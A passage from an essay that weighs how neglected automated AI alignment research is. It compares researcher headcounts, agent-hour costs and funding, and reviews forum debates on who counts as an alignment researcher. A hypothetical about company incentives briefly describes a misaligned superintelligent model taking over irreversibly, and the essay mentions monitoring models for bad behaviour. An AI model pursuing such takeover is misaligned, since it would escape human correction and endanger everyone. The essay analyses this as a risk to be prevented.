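| Reverse engineering, low estimate | 100 | 1% |
| Reverse engineering, high estimate | 200 | 0.5% |

Weak-to-strong generalization is therefore 5 to 100 times as neglected. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 6 and 141 people, give a ratio of 22.

The advantage shrinks as people join. With logarithmic returns, adding ten people to an agenda with 2 people does about 37 times as much as adding ten to an equally tractable agenda with 200, rather than 100 times. A difference in tractability could also cancel the advantage. The mathematics example is from a post that also appeared as *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. If reverse engineering were 100 times as tractable, which is just within that range, weak-to-strong generalization would have no advantage even on the estimates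 that favour it most.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, rejects the method. It points out that the formula fails for a problem nobody works on, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. It also argues that terms that cancel add no information. Defenders usually reply that people find the separate factors easier to estimate than the whole.

A more serious objection for alignment is that some problems, such as inventing a vaccine, yield no benefit until somebody finishes the last piece. The essay suggests that making advanced AI friendly might be another. Suppose it takes 1,000 researcher-years to build an automated researcher that people can trust, and anything less is useless. One agenda has received 900 researcher-years and another has received 10. If only 150 more are available before the system is needed, a funder should give them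 to the crowded agenda, because the neglected one can't finish. Automated alignment research isn't entirely like this, since Anthropic's agents have already found ways to reduce faults in small models. But handing research over completely probably does require the work to be nearly finished.

### When agents do part of the work

Headcounts measure neglectedness badly once agents do some of the research. If a funder bought $1 million of agent time for weak-to-strong generalization at $22 an hour, the price in Anthropic's April experiment, it would get about 45,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. A headcount would still show 2–20 people working on the agenda.

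The table adds the agents to the people. Nobody knows how much research an agent-hour is worth, so it tries two values.

| Resources in one year | Weak-to-strong, researcher-years | Reverse engineering, researcher-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2–20 | 100–200 | 5–100 |
| $1 million of agents for weak-to-strong, with ten agent-hours worth one human hour | 4.5–22.5 | 100–200 | 4–44 |
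| The same agents, with each hour worth one human hour | 27–45 | 100–200 | 2–7 |
| $1 million of agents for each agenda, with each hour worth one human hour | 27–45 | 125–225 | 3–8 |

A single modest grant could therefore remove most of the apparent neglect, if agents really can replace people.

Adding the number of agents to the number of people is a mistake if agents need people to direct and check them. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, a member of the 80,000 Hours team suggested multiplying the square root of funding by the square root of talent, so that more of either makes the other more useful. Take an agenda with 4 people and 400 agents. If people and agents are interchangeable, a fifth person adds about 0.25% to the agenda's resources. If they combine as the comment suggests, with agents in place of funding, a fifth person adds 12% and another agent adds 0.1%.

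When a problem receives several kinds of resource, 80,000 Hours judges its neglectedness by the most plentiful one. It counts one full-time worker as equivalent to $100,000 a year. By the rough estimate in the previous section, Resolution might spend about $52 million on automation over two years, including pay for about 11 staff. That is about $26 million a year, equivalent to 260 workers, so automation looks about 24 times less neglected by money than by headcount. Money is the better measure for research that a program can score, but the number of experts matters more for research that experts have to judge.

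### The case that it is neglected

Few people work on automated alignment research under that name. Neither of the 2025 counts has a category for it, and Anthropic's three published projects have only eight authors in total. But others do this work without using the name. Mechanist, the interpretability system described earlier, has twenty authors, and engineers also build research agents for a lab's own use. 80,000 Hours warns that even obscure problems usually attract some group's attention, and it assumes that every problem already receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

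Problems also look like better priorities when they are defined narrowly. "Combating malaria" scores higher than "global health", and anyone can make an agenda look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers at the AI companies do this with their own work, thinking of themselves as the only person pursuing a particular agenda and concluding that they have to stay. He would rather they thought of themselves as safety researchers, whose work the company would partly replace if they left.

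The framework provides a safeguard by requiring importance and neglectedness to refer to the same problem. A funder who credits automation with the full benefit of aligning very powerful AI also has to count everyone whose work that would require, including researchers on scalable oversight and control. That is far more than eight people. Few people probably have automating alignment research as their main job, but that doesn't make it 100 times as neglected as interpretability.

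Spending also looks small relative to the role of automation in the companies' plans. Irving says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share roughly one strategy: train models to have good character, have them help supervise their successors, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. Under this strategy, AI systems do much of the alignment work, although supervising a model in training is not the same as doing research. Yet Anthropic's published experiments each cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, judging by the reported prices.

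A small share of a large budget can still be a lot of money. If a company spent $5 billion a year on research compute and 3% went to safety work done by agents, that would be $150 million, nearly as much as the full Resolution grant. Automation's important place in the companies' plans is evidence that it matters, which counts toward importance in the formula, but it doesn't show that an extra dollar would go further there. Outside the companies, the claim that automated alignment research is neglected was much stronger before the Resolution grant in July 2026.

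The time to prepare may also be short. Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive in two to three years, though he accepts that it could take ten and hopes it will. A deadline makes every agenda more neglected in one sense, because less total work will go into it. Twenty people would put in 60 researcher-years over three years and 400 over twenty. One more researcher-year would add 1.7% to the smaller total and 0.25% to the larger one.

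But that applies equally to older agendas. Automation has an advantage only because agent-hours are quick to buy, whereas training a researcher takes years. To use that advantage, someone must build the tools and checks before the money arrives, so the argument supports funding preparation now more than funding huge numbers of agents. Irving also hopes that some of the missing theory is mathematically shallow, in which case it could advance within six months or a year.

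### The case that AI companies will do it anyway

AI companies have strong reasons to automate research regardless of what funders do. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher, and Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. The same agents can also work on alignment.

AI companies have weaker incentives to make sure an agent's alignment research is right. Irving gives the example of a hypothetical company training superintelligent models, where each generation has a 20% chance of a serious mistake in capabilities and a 20% chance of one in alignment. A capabilities mistake produces a weak model, which the company eventually notices and fixes, so it would expect to lose one generation in five this way. An alignment mistake lets the model take over, which can't be undone, and the chance of avoiding that for five generations is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%.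 The percentages are illustrative, but if alignment failures in superintelligent models are hard to see in advance, ordinary commercial feedback would improve an agent's coding much more reliably than its judgement about alignment.

General progress in AI also supplies much of what automated alignment research needs. Resolution's founders note that if artificial general intelligence is possible, then so is automated alignment research, by definition, though perhaps not before the AI systems become misaligned. They give two signs that it may be feasible now: coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, and frontier models have begun to do mathematical research, including disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Probably very little of the funding for either advance came from alignment budgets.

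80,000 Hours calls this kind of help indirect effort. Its example is ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers the problem's tractability score instead. Suppose automated alignment research receives $50 million a year directly and benefits from general AI research as much as it would from another $950 million. Doubling the direct spending would then raise the effective total by only 5%. With logarithmic returns, this would achieve about a fourteenth as much as doubling the effective total. A funder who counted only the $50 million, without lowering the tractability score, would badly overestimate the value of a grant.

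Most of that help is with writing code, running experiments and proving clearly stated theorems, but models still lack the best researchers' judgement. Resolution's founders plan to give human experts many chances to use this judgement and to collect data that models can learn it from. Models might also gain this judgement through general progress. Irving expects companies to keep buying data on tasks that are harder to check, and he doubts that models' skill at those tasks will lag by years. But there are no data yet from superintelligent systems, so practice on ordinary tasks may not prepare agents to predict how such systems fail.

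The remaining argument is that outside money adds little. A commenter on an alignment forum points out that the main AI companies have grown enormously and now share much less. Outsiders have less influence over them and less access to large models, especially for training. A grant could also pay for work that a company would have done anyway. If a company would have done 80% of a $10 million project at about the same time, the grant adds only about as much as $2 million spent on work nobody else would do.

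This is a good reason not to fund a university group to repeat Anthropic's search for fixes to sycophancy. It is a weaker objection to funding theory, because Irving says the companies do hardly any. He wants Resolution to find proofs or small experiments that show one training method succeeding where another fails, so that companies could then try the successful method on their own systems. But Resolution's founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train frontier models, so outside research can be neglected and still have no effect.

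Automation technology is not neglected, and funding ordinary research agents is likely to duplicate what companies already do. Work on checking agents' research where no score exists, on theory, and on tools that outsiders can use looks much more neglected. Publicly known spending on this work was small until the Resolution grant.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

The answer also depends on how many people already work on alignment, and researchers disagree about that by roughly a factor of ten. The day after Resolution's launch, two people who work on AI safety posted *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* to correct the assumption that a large part of the AI safety community works on making superintelligent systems follow human values or instructions. Their list of those working on this directly contained the Alignment Research Center, probably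 Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently. They counted evaluations, control and policy as indirect work. They later softened the title, which they called unnecessarily provocative, and said they were neutral about whether the situation was bad.

In the longest reply, a commenter argued that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising capable models, how training generalises, interpretability and finding faults in a model's behaviour. Many of these researchers hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and then keep "building the plane as we fly it". The commenter thought their techniques and lessons would probably still matter for stronger systems, but agreed there is a real chance they will break down if AI starts to improve very quickly. The commenter also said that machine-learning researchers,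 policymakers and effective altruists all underrate foundational work.

Other commenters questioned which work the post counted. One asked why an ambitious, speculative form of interpretability counted when work that builds on today's interpretability methods didn't. Another couldn't see why debate counted, since it only produces a training signal and won't keep working at every level of capability. Someone else defended the narrow definition, arguing that people who want to align current systems will favour methods that work because the model is weak. Several readers named groups that the post had missed even under its narrow definition.

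One comment distinguishes two goals that explain much of the disagreement. Some researchers want techniques that work at any level of AI capability. Others want to align the earliest superintelligent systems, which would then have time to work out how to align their successors. The second goal may be much easier, and it depends on automated alignment research. Under the post's narrow definition, most work towards this goal counts as indirect, because people are aligning today's models so that they can help align later ones.

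If the narrow definition gives 30 people, a number chosen for illustration, and the broad one gives 300, one more researcher adds 3.3% under the narrow definition and 0.33% under the broad one. But the narrow definition also covers a smaller problem, so the larger percentage is a real advantage only if methods from incremental research won't carry over to superintelligence, and a headcount can't show whether they will.

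### Academic work and too few approaches

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) argues that the usual counts also leave out relevant work at universities. Academics study how to make systems robust or transparent without calling it alignment. The post starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It divides their work into capabilities and short-term safety, then estimates what share of each would help with long-term safety:

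relevant share = (capabilities share × overlap with short-term safety × overlap with long-term safety) + (short-term safety share × overlap with long-term safety)

For example, suppose 80% of the work is on capabilities and 5% is on short-term safety. If 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and 10% of short-term safety work helps in the long term, the relevant share is 0.4% + 0.5% = 0.9%, or 810 of 90,000 academics. The post assumes their work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 162 people. A review the post cites found about 110 researchers publishing explicitly on AI safety in 2019, so with these invented percentages, academia would have contributed more than those researchers did.

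Commenters thought the 80% discount was too small. One guessed that researchers connected to effective altruism produced about 70% of the value. There were 110 of those researchers, so the 810 relevant academics would have contributed as much as 47 of them, and the discount would have to be 94%. Another objection was that nearly every field has large academic fields close to it. Many academics study animals, for instance, but that doesn't mean animal welfare gets enough attention. The post itself concluded that AI safety was still highly neglected relative to its importance.

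The numbers are out of date, but the problem remains. Researchers who build agents for chemistry or check mathematical proofs by computer may be developing tools for automated alignment research without knowing it. Their work is what 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. A funder should therefore look for academic tools to adapt before paying anyone to build new ones.

Irving thinks the larger problem is a lack of variety. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a summary of his October 2025 keynote at an Alignment Project conference, describes alignment as a small field with few resources and only a handful of approaches. When he and his co-founders launched Resolution, they complained that the AI companies' safety teams pursue too narrow a range of ideas and rely mainly on experiments.

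Whether that is fair depends partly on what counts as a separate approach. Irving himself says the companies train character quite differently. Anthropic relies mainly on explaining good conduct, with a few strict rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. These differences could matter a lot in practice, but both methods rely on the hope that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones. Irving worries that companies have no evidence about what happens beyond human-level ability, so methods that look different could fail together. Resolution's founders also have an interest in saying that the labs have left a gap, because they are raising money to fill it.

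Automation could make the concentration worse. When Anthropic's agents worked on sycophancy, nearly all their methods were variations on one published technique. A thousand agents that start from the same literature may add a lot of labour to the approaches that already have the most. If Irving is right, funders should ask which approaches the agents will explore as well as how many hours they will run.

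### Choosing research because it is neglected

AE Studio considers neglectedness when choosing research. A commenter from the company wrote on the *PSA* post that AE Studio and the AI Alignment Foundation work on various "neglected approaches", and especially want ones that would survive recursive self-improvement and have a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a model safer, so a negative tax means the safer model is also more useful or cheaper to run.

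Favoring neglected approaches makes sense as a way to explore. 80,000 Hours points out that an approach nobody has tried could turn out to be easier than people think, and that finding out has value in itself. If 20 untested ideas cost $200,000 each to investigate and one of them works, that success costs $4 million, which could be a better use of the money than adding it to an agenda that already has hundreds of researchers.

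However, an approach may be neglected because it is unpromising. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for staying away. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches, of which 100 are good, and researchers pursue 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They then pursue 80 good and 180 bad approaches, and neglect 20 good and 720 bad ones. A pursued approach has a 31% chance of being good, about eleven times the 2.7% chance for a neglected one. A neglectedness ratio of 100 would make up for that difference, but a ratio of 5 would not. If researchers instead followed fashions unrelated to quality, pursued and neglected approaches would both have a 10% chance of being good, and the neglected ones would be the better choice.

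The reasons for neglecting automated alignment research no longer fully apply. Until late 2025, agents were too weak to run many experiments, so funders sensibly put their money elsewhere. Low spending in those years is therefore poor evidence of whether the work is promising now.

Opinions differ more on theory. Irving says the companies avoid it because they learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. A commenter on the PSA post agrees with the companies, arguing that developers reached today's AI by trial and error and will have to align it the same way. Others note that people canned food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. Critics reply that those inventors could survive their mistakes. An explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, whereas a failed experiment on a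 superintelligent system could kill everyone. Whether the companies are right to neglect theory therefore depends on whether they will be able to correct their mistakes.

AE Studio's interest in negative alignment taxes partly eases the worry about outsiders' influence, because a company would have a commercial reason to adopt an alignment method that also improved its product. But for the same reason, such a method wouldn't stay neglected for long once someone showed it worked. Outside money would do the most good before then, while the idea still looks too unpromising for a company to test.
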